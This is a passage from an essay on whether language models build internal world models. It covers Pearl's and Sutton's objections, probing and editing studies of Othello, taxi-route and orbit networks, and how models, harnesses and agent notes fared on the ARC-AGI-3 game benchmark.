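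Hu Hanyan (2026), in *Turing Award Winner Richard Sutton*, a report in Chinese, describes a talk in which Sutton reserved the word "model" for something abstract enough to answer questions such as "Will I be happy if I take this job?" He thinks it too narrow to picture a world model as a simulator of low-level physics. His view seems to help his opponents, because people have written a great deal about jobs they came to regret, and a language model can learn more about that from text than a robot could from pushing things around.

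### Pearl's second thoughts

Judea Pearl also doubts that language models have a model of their own, but his reasons have changed. In 2018 he argued that no amount of passively collected data can answer questions about actions. After ChatGPT answered some of these questions, Pearl told Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, that he had to reconsider his proof because he hadn't allowed for data that consists of text, which may itself contain causal information.

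Pearl tested ChatGPT with a puzzle about a firing squad in which a captain gives a signal, two riflemen shoot and the prisoner dies. He asked whether the prisoner would have lived if the first rifleman had held his fire. After some prompting, ChatGPT answered that the prisoner would still have died, because the second rifleman would have fired. Pearl called this an A+ answer but held that ChatGPT "doesn't have a causal model itself". He said it would need prompting from scratch for a story about inoculations with the same causal structure.

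That was a claim about what the system could do, and it is hard to believe of the systems that prove theorems in 2026. Pearl's later argument doesn't depend on it. In *Turing Award Winner*, an interview with Peterman, he says that language models learn from "assumptions-laden world models authored by you and me", not from any data about the world itself. For example, a doctor has already interpreted the patients' records before writing the article that the model is trained on. According to a summary of another interview, *Aleksander Molak interviews Judea Pearl*, he has called the models' output a "salad of rumors".

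Pearl told Peterman that the real test is to give a system raw data, such as records of patients who smoke and patients who don't, let it run some experiments, and see whether it can act as a scientist without access to anybody's articles. He thinks today's language models can't. This would be a fair test of whether a system can build a model unaided, but few humans would pass it, since medical researchers also start from textbooks.

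Pearl values world models because they are compact and let a system work out answers when it needs them instead of storing them. Suppose ten yes-or-no factors affect one another. An experimenter can leave each factor alone, force it to "yes" or force it to "no", which makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible experiments. If each factor depends directly on at most two others, a causal model needs at most four probabilities per factor, or 40 in all. Pearl has argued that faking correct causal answers would take so much memory that a successful fake would amount to the real thing. He thinks language models avoid needing this memory by taking the answers from people.

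But a language model can't copy the answer to a question about a story that somebody has just made up. It has to apply a causal pattern from its training to the new case. The solver who opens the lock with a wiring diagram still reasons from a model, even though someone else drew the diagram. Pearl's point is a good one about who made the original discoveries.

### A board inside a network

These arguments are about what training could produce. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues examined what it did produce, using the test that Li later helped turn into a definition of a world model. They trained a small network of the same type as language models on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips them. The network was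 trained only on lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C4", from 20 million games of random legal play. Nobody gave it the rules or told it that there was a board.

When the network continued new games, its top choice of move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained a second network without any games that began with one particular opening move. The second network continued games with that opening almost as reliably as the first.

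They next trained a probe to read each square's state (black, white or empty) from the network's internal activity. It was wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Finally, they changed the activity so that the probe would read one disc as the other colour, and checked whether the network's predicted moves fit the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, against 2.68 if the network had ignored the change. The edits worked even for positions that no legal game can reach.

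One weakness was that a simple linear probe did badly, so the researchers had to use a more complicated one, which might have computed part of the board itself. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg removed this doubt in 2023. They found that the network records each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. With those labels, a linear probe was right about 99% of the time.

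A 2024 essay, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, found that the network computes the board using many separate local rules, roughly of the form "if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4 has changed hands". A human programmer would write one general rule for flipping discs. The local rules are still more than a list of unconnected habits, because they all contribute to one representation of the board, which the network uses to choose legal moves.

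Lists of moves describe an Othello game completely, whereas ordinary writing describes the real world incompletely and sometimes falsely. Still, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that a linear probe on Meta's largest Llama 2 model could explain about 91% of the variation in the latitude and longitude of places around the world. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether a model uses such information by asking a Claude model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the activity that stood for Texas with the pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

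### Good directions from a bad map

Keyon Vafa, Justin Chen and colleagues reported a more worrying result in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions between places in New York. The directions were generated from a street map with about 4,600 intersections, built from taxi records. A network trained on shortest routes gave valid directions about 99% of the time, and a probe could identify the current intersection from the network's activity about 90% of the time.

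The researchers then tested whether the network's behaviour fitted any single map. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, any valid continuation of one is also valid for the other. The network treated such pairs alike in only about 10% of cases. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by its directions, they found streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over one another.

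The faults mattered when trips were disrupted. When the researchers forced the network to take a different legal turn 1% of the time, as a closed street might, the share of valid trips fell from 99% to about two thirds. Networks trained on random wandering through the city coped much better than those trained on efficient routes, presumably because wandering reaches places that efficient routes avoid.

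In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Peter Chang and colleagues turned to physics. They trained a network on the positions of planets in simulated solar systems until it predicted orbits almost perfectly. Then they trained it a little further to output the force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that had found the law should have picked this up quickly. It did badly, and when the researchers searched for a formula that matched its answers, they got a meaningless tangle of sines that changed from one sample of solar systems to another. Large language models that can recite Newton's law did no better when the researchers showed them some forces without saying what the numbers were.

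Vafa and colleagues compare the network to Johannes Kepler, who described the shape and timing of orbits decades before Newton explained them. The comparison can also support the view that the network has a model, because Kepler's laws are a model of orbits even though they leave out forces and are no help with a falling apple. Craik likewise counted Kelvin's tide predictor as a model, although it leaves out the pull of the Moon. The further training is also an imperfect test, because it measures what a network learns most easily from a few examples and can miss knowledge stored in another form.

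### Does a patchwork count as a model?

The taxi network may still have a model of New York even if that model is in fragments, since human models are often patchy too. The anthropologist Willett Kempton estimated in 1986 that between a quarter and a half of Americans thought a thermostat worked like a valve, so that turning it up further would heat a cold room faster. This is false of most heating systems, but people who believe it can still keep their houses comfortable.

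People's mental maps can also be geometrically impossible. In 1983 Ian Moar and Gordon Bower asked people to judge the directions between places in a town they knew well. The angles implied by their judgements were too close to 90 degrees, so the three angles of a triangle added up to more than 180 degrees. No flat map could contain those triangles, just as none could contain the taxi network's streets. Yet people don't usually conclude from this that the residents had no mental model of their town.

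If fragments of a model count as internal models in people, even when they are wrong, they should count in networks too. It seems more useful to ask how much a model covers and how consistent its parts are. The taxi network's map covers the routes in its training but is unreliable away from them. The Othello network's rules are consistent enough to keep one board up to date.

An important difference between people and the taxi network is that a driver who meets a closed street can look at the signs and correct a mistake, while the network receives only its own list of turns. Modern language models are in between, because they can look at a map or run a program and revise their plans, but they lose what they learn this way when the conversation ends unless somebody saves it.

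### Theorems and what they settle

Until recently, someone who denied that language models think could point to hard problems they couldn't solve, but that argument no longer works. Gowers wrote *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) in August, days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. One was a question about colouring networks that Gowers, a Fields medallist, hadn't necessarily expected to see solved in his lifetime. He still thought the models weren't better than all humans at every part of mathematics, because if they were, their speed would have let them produce far more results.

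VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes ten days in November in which AI systems helped to prove the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis and several other long-standing conjectures. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis with Anthropic's model Claude and published a 17-million-line version for the proof checker Lean.

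In the same month Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which mathematicians had been trying to settle since the late 1970s. The statement concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The formulas for larger grids have many more terms, but a shortcut computes the determinant of an n × n grid in roughly n³ steps. The theorem implies that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of n.

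Pure imitation doesn't explain these results, since nobody had written the proofs down. Sutton gave his answer before most of the results appeared. In mathematics, he told Sequoia Capital, people know what the allowed operations are, and Lean works out the effect of each step. The system doesn't have to learn how its world behaves. He had told Patel much the same in 2025, when he likened mathematics to "standard planning". According to Jin Yezi's *Father of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another report in Chinese, he cited AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving system, as evidence for learning from experience.

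He is right that proofs are weak evidence about a model of the physical world. But Lean's rules allow an enormous number of steps at every point in a proof, and almost none of them help. A system that finds a long proof must have learned which steps are promising, because the rules don't contain that knowledge. This knowledge narrows the search, like the clicks in Simon's example of the safe.

According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, Sutton has also said that ordinary generative AI can't evaluate its own results. A proof checker supplies that evaluation, so his criticism applies best where there is no checker.

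### What a denial can still rest on

One remaining argument that language models don't think is that they stop learning when training ends. This is a real limitation, but a doubtful reason to deny that they think. After an operation in 1953, the American patient Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, though he could still learn motor skills. He continued to hold conversations and do crosswords, and nobody doubted that he was thinking.

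Another objection is that thinking involves more than language or mathematics. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, holds that intelligence involves far more than language. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses why AI doesn't think or reason as humans do, and how to measure it better. Both are reasons to expect odd gaps in what language models can do. But a mind can be unlike a human one and still think, as most people suppose crows do.

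Philosophers have tried to find a way to judge whether a model understands that doesn't depend on its performance. In *Passing Pearl's Mini-Turing Test*, Justin Tiehen discusses Pearl's proposal to test whether a machine can answer causal questions about a simple story as well as a three-year-old can. Tiehen expects language models to pass, and takes this to show that the test is faulty, because a model could pass without grasping what an intervention is. He therefore needs another way to tell whether something grasps it, and editing experiments are an obvious candidate. If changing the internal state that represents one cause changes the model's answers about that cause's effects and nothing else, it becomes harder to say what the model lacks.

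Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang make a different argument in *Why ChatGPT Doesn't Think* (2024): thinkers are by nature rational, a rational being responds correctly to its evidence, and ChatGPT doesn't. The argument depends mostly on the first premise, but people often respond badly to evidence. If thinkers only have to be rational on the whole, the conclusion depends on how good current models are and gets weaker as they improve.

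On the other side, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models meet the conditions that the main philosophical theories set for having internal representations. They base this partly on studies like the Othello one. They find the evidence inconclusive on whether the models also have stable dispositions to act, which beliefs and desires seem to require.

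In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever attribute understanding, beliefs, desires and intentions to language models. They reject arguments of the form "it's just predicting the next word". A brain is just cells exchanging signals, and it thinks. This comparison answers the argument, but it isn't evidence that any particular model thinks. Most people would say that Block's machine, which only looks up its next line, doesn't think.

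Vafa and colleagues probably provide the best reason to deny that language models have a model of the world. A system can be very good at its usual task and still hold fragments that contradict one another. Researchers can test whether this is true of the largest language models, and in which subjects.

### Language models on the four-step scale

The orbit network has tracking states, since it follows the planets without representing anyone's actions. The Othello network has a narrow simulator. Given a game that ends in a move nobody has played, it computes the resulting board. The taxi network has a simulator that is reliable only near familiar routes. Large language models probably have many partial simulators, good in some subjects and poor in others, and any self-model they have is probably among the poorer ones.

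Craik's three steps describe a language model fairly well. People translated events into symbols by writing them down, and a model trained on that text derives new symbols from it. The model turns symbols back into events when it controls a computer, or a person does so by acting on its answer. Campbell and Simon could point to the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Patel told Sutton that in this reasoning a model often tries an approach, rejects it as wrong and starts again. Brooks would see the lack of continual contact with the world as the main fault.

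As with the Sokoban network, the editing experiments count against the view that models exist only in an observer's description. But an observer can easily attribute too much to a network. Anyone who saw only the taxi network's ordinary trips would have concluded that it had a good map of New York.

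## Games without instructions: the ARC-AGI-3 test

The taxi network seemed to have learned the layout of New York until it had to leave its usual routes. To find out whether a system understands a situation, researchers need situations it hasn't trained for and a way to tell whether it worked out what to do or succeeded by chance. ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games, is an attempt to provide both. The ARC Prize Foundation, founded by the AI researchers François Chollet and Mike Knoop, released it in March 2026. The player, human or machine, gets no explanation of the rules or how to win.

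The ARC Prize Foundation's two earlier tests used static puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains why these tests were no longer enough. In one run, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids written as numbers and noted in its reasoning that 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta. The ARC puzzles use that code, but the prompt hadn't mentioned colours or ARC. The foundation suspects that companies have trained models, deliberately or not, on huge numbers of similar puzzles, so puzzles meant to be new may be fairly familiar to them.

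### How the games work

On each turn the player sees a board of 64 × 64 squares in up to 16 colours, then presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move, or clicks on a square. Nothing on the board changes until the player acts. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols and rely only on basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and that some bounce or fall. In the public game ls20, the player carries a symbol around a map and must transform it several times to match its target. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

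Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished on their first attempt. Its claim that humans can solve every game means only that each game met this standard. Twenty-five of the games are public. The other 110 are hidden, half for testing companies' models and half for a yearly competition.

### A score that punishes wasted moves

The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people. If people need h actions for a level and the agent needs a, its score for the level is

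S = min(1.15, h/a)².

The 1.15 limits how much an agent can gain by beating people. The baseline h is roughly the median among people who finished the level at their first attempt. If they needed ten actions, an agent's score falls quickly as it uses more:

| Actions used by the agent | Score for the level |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 12 | 69% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 4% |

The foundation stops a company's model once it has used five times as many actions as people need, so the lowest score for a finished level is 4%.

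Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. Suppose an agent matches people on the first two levels, needs twice as many actions on the third, and never finishes the fourth. Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) / 15, or 25%.

The score counts only actions in the game, and an agent may reason for as long as it likes before each one. Suppose people need 11 tries to open the lock with ten switches. Someone who tries settings at random needs 512.5 on average, which would score about 0.05%. Someone who tests 500 settings on the wiring diagram and then opens the lock on the first try gets full marks. Trial and error therefore lowers the score only when it happens in the game, not in the head. That makes the score a good measure of what separates Dennett's Popperian creatures from his Skinnerian ones, but it can't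 settle whether Craik's followers or Simon are right about how the thinking is done.

### Search programs in the 2025 preview

The foundation tested the format in summer 2025 with three public games and a 30-day competition judged on three hidden ones. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that programs built around search finished the most levels. The winner, StochasticGoose, was a small neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture. In one game it made nearly 350 clicks without any result before it learned what was clickable. It finished 18 levels and scored 12.58%, using 255,964 actions, or about 14,000 per level.

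The runner-up, Blind Squirrel, built a graph in which every picture was a point and every action a link from one picture to the next. It stopped trying actions that changed nothing or led in a circle. Whenever its score improved, it worked backwards through the graph to estimate how far each picture was from success, and trained a small network to prefer actions that led closer to success. It finished 13 levels and scored 6.71%.

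Both programs contain something like a model. StochasticGoose could predict whether an action would do something, but not what. Blind Squirrel's graph could join steps it had taken into a new route, much as a rat might in a maze it knows. But the graph held nothing about pictures that hadn't come up yet, whereas a person who sees a key turn one block expects it to turn the next block too.

One entry combined a language model with a small purpose-built programming language. It finished only five levels in 11,890 actions but scored 8.04%, more than Blind Squirrel, presumably because it wasted fewer moves.

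The foundation admitted that random search could beat some of the preview games. For the full release, it aimed to reject levels that random play would solve more often than once in 10,000 attempts, though it allowed easier opening levels.

### Under one percent

When the full test came out in March 2026, the strongest public models did worse than the search programs had in the preview, although the games were harder. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. The prompt told them only that they were playing a game and should try to win.

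A model needs software, called a harness, to pass it the board and carry out its moves. A more elaborate harness can also give the model tools, stored memories or advice. The foundation kept its own harness minimal, and the paper *ARC-AGI-3* gives an experiment as one reason. Researchers built harnesses while looking at only three of the public games, and the foundation then tested those harnesses on the rest. With a harness from Duke University that let the model write code to search its own record of play, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one variant of a game. On another game it scored 0% with and without the harness. So the models could read the boards well enough, but the foundation concluded that a score from a specially built harness partly reflects the work of the people who built it.

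ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays by two later models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. It calls their most common failure "True Local Effect, False World Model." In one game, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to reproduce a picture. Opus 4.7 had noted by the fourth move that one key turned the bucket and by the sixth that another dipped it, but it never combined the two into a plan.

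The models also mistook the games for famous ones, such as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong, and wasted moves testing rules from those games.

A model can finish a level without learning how the game works. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions, though its reasoning wrongly described a click as teleporting the character. The mistake didn't prevent it from finishing that level, but the second level required the player to push shapes into matching places, and Opus kept clicking on the targets to "fill" them.

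Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 settled quickly on a theory and acted on it even when it was false. GPT-5.5 came up with more ideas, including some correct ones, but didn't commit to any of them. This comparison is somewhat uncertain because GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the normal test, so ARC Prize used a separate run that asked it to explain itself. Other AI models read the replays first, and then a person checked the findings.

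These failures suggest that a system with a low score may still have a model. Opus had a model of the game in which the character teleported, but it was wrong. StochasticGoose could hardly have made the same mistake, because it had no model of what a click was for.

### What a player has to remember

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI credits with solving a long-standing problem about networks, scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness. OpenAI's models write private reasoning before they answer. The official harness discarded that reasoning after every move, so Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, and had to interpret the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Each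 board has 4,096 squares, so the record could hold about 40 boards at most.

OpenAI changed two settings so that Sol kept its private reasoning from one move to the next and used compaction, summarizing the record when it got too long and continuing from the summary. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. The human baseline comes only from people who finished each level, and OpenAI estimated from the game records that the average human tester scored 48%.

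The company was testing its own model on the easier games, but its explanation is plausible, since a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly. The Decoder reports that Chollet welcomed the finding. He saw a possible problem in using different settings for different companies' models, but thought it acceptable if testers clearly state the settings and costs.

ARC Prize later tested the idea itself. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results on hidden games for two set-ups. In the standard set-up, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The provider adapter set-up adds retained reasoning and compaction. OpenAI's software lets users set how much effort a model spends on reasoning.

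| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The score depended a lot on the effort setting in the standard set-up but hardly at all with the adapter. Even at the lowest setting, where there should be little private reasoning to keep, the adapter raised the score by more than 60 points. Keeping the reasoning therefore probably does not explain the whole gain, and better management of the long record may matter as much.

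With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions per level on average.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the software for the 99.9% score. That can't be right as it stands, because GPT-5.6 Sol also had retained reasoning and compaction and reached only 38.3% on easier games. These settings let Astra use an ability that Sol had to a much smaller degree.

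The gap between the set-ups persisted in the results ARC Prize published on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% without one, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best standard score, 81.2%. The competition for open-source systems, which have to run offline, ended with a winning score of 72.56%, and the grand prize remains unclaimed. The foundation plans a new test for early 2027 that will require players to invent ideas as well as apply them.

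### Agents that keep notes and write code

NVIDIA obtained a similar improvement with different software. Its system, Agentic Variation Operators (AVO), began as an evolutionary programming system like AlphaEvolve, except that an agent decides what to inspect, change and test before submitting a new program. NVIDIA (2026) describes using it to speed up code for the company's chips, where the agent explored more than 500 directions and kept 40 versions. For ARC-AGI-3, the researchers connected the same agent to the games. It has a memory that lasts the whole run and tools for writing and running code, and a separate supervisor steps in when progress stalls.

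NVIDIA reports that AVO raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, finishing all 183 levels of the public games. But the 30% matches Opus 5's score on the official leaderboard, which uses hidden games, so the two scores probably come from different tests. The public games are also easier. The foundation released a program that gets 100% on all of them by replaying the moves of human players, which shows how little a perfect public score can mean. That program is a lookup table much like Block's conversation machine. As far as anyone has reported, AVO isn't a lookup table, but its score alone couldn't show that.

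The open competition moved in the same direction. ARC Prize awarded its first mid-year prizes to three systems built on small language models rather than on search alone. The winning team, Tufa Labs, had also made StochasticGoose. In its new entry, The Duck, a language model writes and runs short Python scripts to examine the board and choose moves. The team found that the model played worse with ready-made tools than when it wrote its own code.

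*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a later entry that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Its agents test guesses about the rules by trying a few moves at a time. Unlike natural selection, they keep a record of failed guesses. They save these, along with the confirmed rules and useful code, in files that remain available when the model's own record of the game has filled up.

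### Efficient once they understand

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people, even in games it could finish. ARC Prize now says this is true only of brute-force methods. The strongest models show a "more binary-like pattern", in which they either fail to grasp how a game works or grasp it and then play about as efficiently as people.

The pattern makes sense if one separates the actions a player uses to find out what the keys do from those it uses to carry out a plan. A program that only searches never stops exploring, because it can't apply what it learns on one level, such as that a key moves one block, to the next. A player with the right rule explores briefly and can then use nearly every move to pursue the goal.

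Köhler was also impressed when his chimpanzees had a smooth run after a period of confusion, but Epstein's pigeons showed that such a run isn't enough to prove understanding. The games have two advantages over the hanging banana. Their designers made each one unlike the others and unlike existing games, so a player can't easily have learned the parts separately. Each game also has several levels that use the same rules in new ways, which provides a built-in test of transfer. Opus 4.7 gained very little from its lucky first level because the second level exposed its false rule.

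Consistent efficiency on hidden games is therefore good evidence that the player can predict the results of actions it hasn't taken. It is hard to see how else an agent could finish nearly every level in half the moves people need. Richens and colleagues' theorem suggests the same, although it would apply only if the agent succeeded at far more goals than these games set.

The evidence has two weaknesses. Astra came out five months after the public games, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what it was trained on. If its training included thousands of similar games, some of what looks like working out a new situation may be recognising an old one. ARC Prize designed the hidden games to differ from the public ones, which reduces this worry but doesn't remove it. The games are also simple worlds in which the same action in the same situation always has the same result and every level has a definite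 end. ARC Prize says that Astra's score isn't proof of general intelligence.

Astra's notes provide more direct evidence. In one game it wrote "L8: hub q2 (8↓)", which records the level and how far a central piece had turned, then listed the lengths of the movable arms and the changes to make to them, in order. In another it noted the turn, the player's position, the direction the player faced, and that the player was carrying nothing.

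ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness where it could write programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a route-finder, then added rules for combat, then a model of how the patrols moved. Another program checked the predictions against what happened in the game. Astra thus built a simulator of the game while playing it.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, accepts this. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls it vindicating that an OpenAI system now builds symbolic models of the world, an approach he had recommended for years. But he says the key question is how robust the ability is, and he regrets that so little is known about how the system works internally.

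### Are the notes part of the thinker?

If the model of the game is in a file, it isn't obvious that Astra has that model. Someone could say that the network only reads and writes text, and that the model of the maze belongs to a Python program.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers discussed a similar case in 1998. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes useful facts in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while a woman named Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto's belief about the address is partly in the notebook. Their argument requires that Otto always carries the notebook, can consult it easily, and trusts what is written in it.

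An agent's files meet these conditions better than Otto's notebook does, because the agent can consult them before every move and has no other way to remember the early part of a long game. This suggests treating the network and its notes as one system, as with AlphaEvolve. The comparison of set-ups, a kind of ablation, also supports this. Astra scored 37 points lower without the retained record, so the system was using the record and not merely producing it. But the record contains everything from half-finished plans to the positions of walls, and the experiment doesn't show which parts mattered. A researcher could learn more by changing one line of the notes, such as the one recording which way a key turns the hub, and checking whether the agent's next moves follow the false rule.

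Rules that an agent discovered by playing are its own work, but advice that engineers wrote into a harness after studying similar games is theirs, like the evaluation function in AlphaEvolve. The foundation is right to keep such advice out of its official test. Retained reasoning contains only what the model itself produced, and human testers were allowed to remember their own thoughts, so the adapter seems the fairer comparison with people. The standard set-up instead measures how well a model chooses what to write down. Writing programs is less comparable to what people did, because the human testers had no computer or even a scratch pad.

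None of this learning changes the network's weights, which is the limitation that Sutton stresses.

### ARC-AGI-3 players on the four-step scale

The program that replays human moves is a fitted response. StochasticGoose has a tracking state, which is its estimate of which actions have an effect. Blind Squirrel's graph is a simulator only for steps it has already tried. Astra, with its notes or its programs, builds a simulator for each new game, which is the clearest case of a simulator outside living things and purpose-built robots. The games don't test for a self-model, since the agent's own limits hardly matter in them.

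The maze programs are close to an ideal example of Craik's idea, since they are small-scale models that can try out alternatives. Simon could answer that Frieder's agents work by guessing rules and discarding the wrong ones. Following Brooks's advice to consult the world instead of a model uses up moves here, because a player can learn what a key does only by pressing it.

The view that models exist only in an observer's description is harder to defend for Astra's notes than for a thermostat, because Astra wrote the notes in its own shorthand before acting on them. Defenders of this view could still say that someone has to read "hub q2" as a statement about a hub. But ARC Prize's readers weren't free to choose any interpretation, because the sync program compared its own predictions with the board and would have found a mismatch whether or not anyone was reading.
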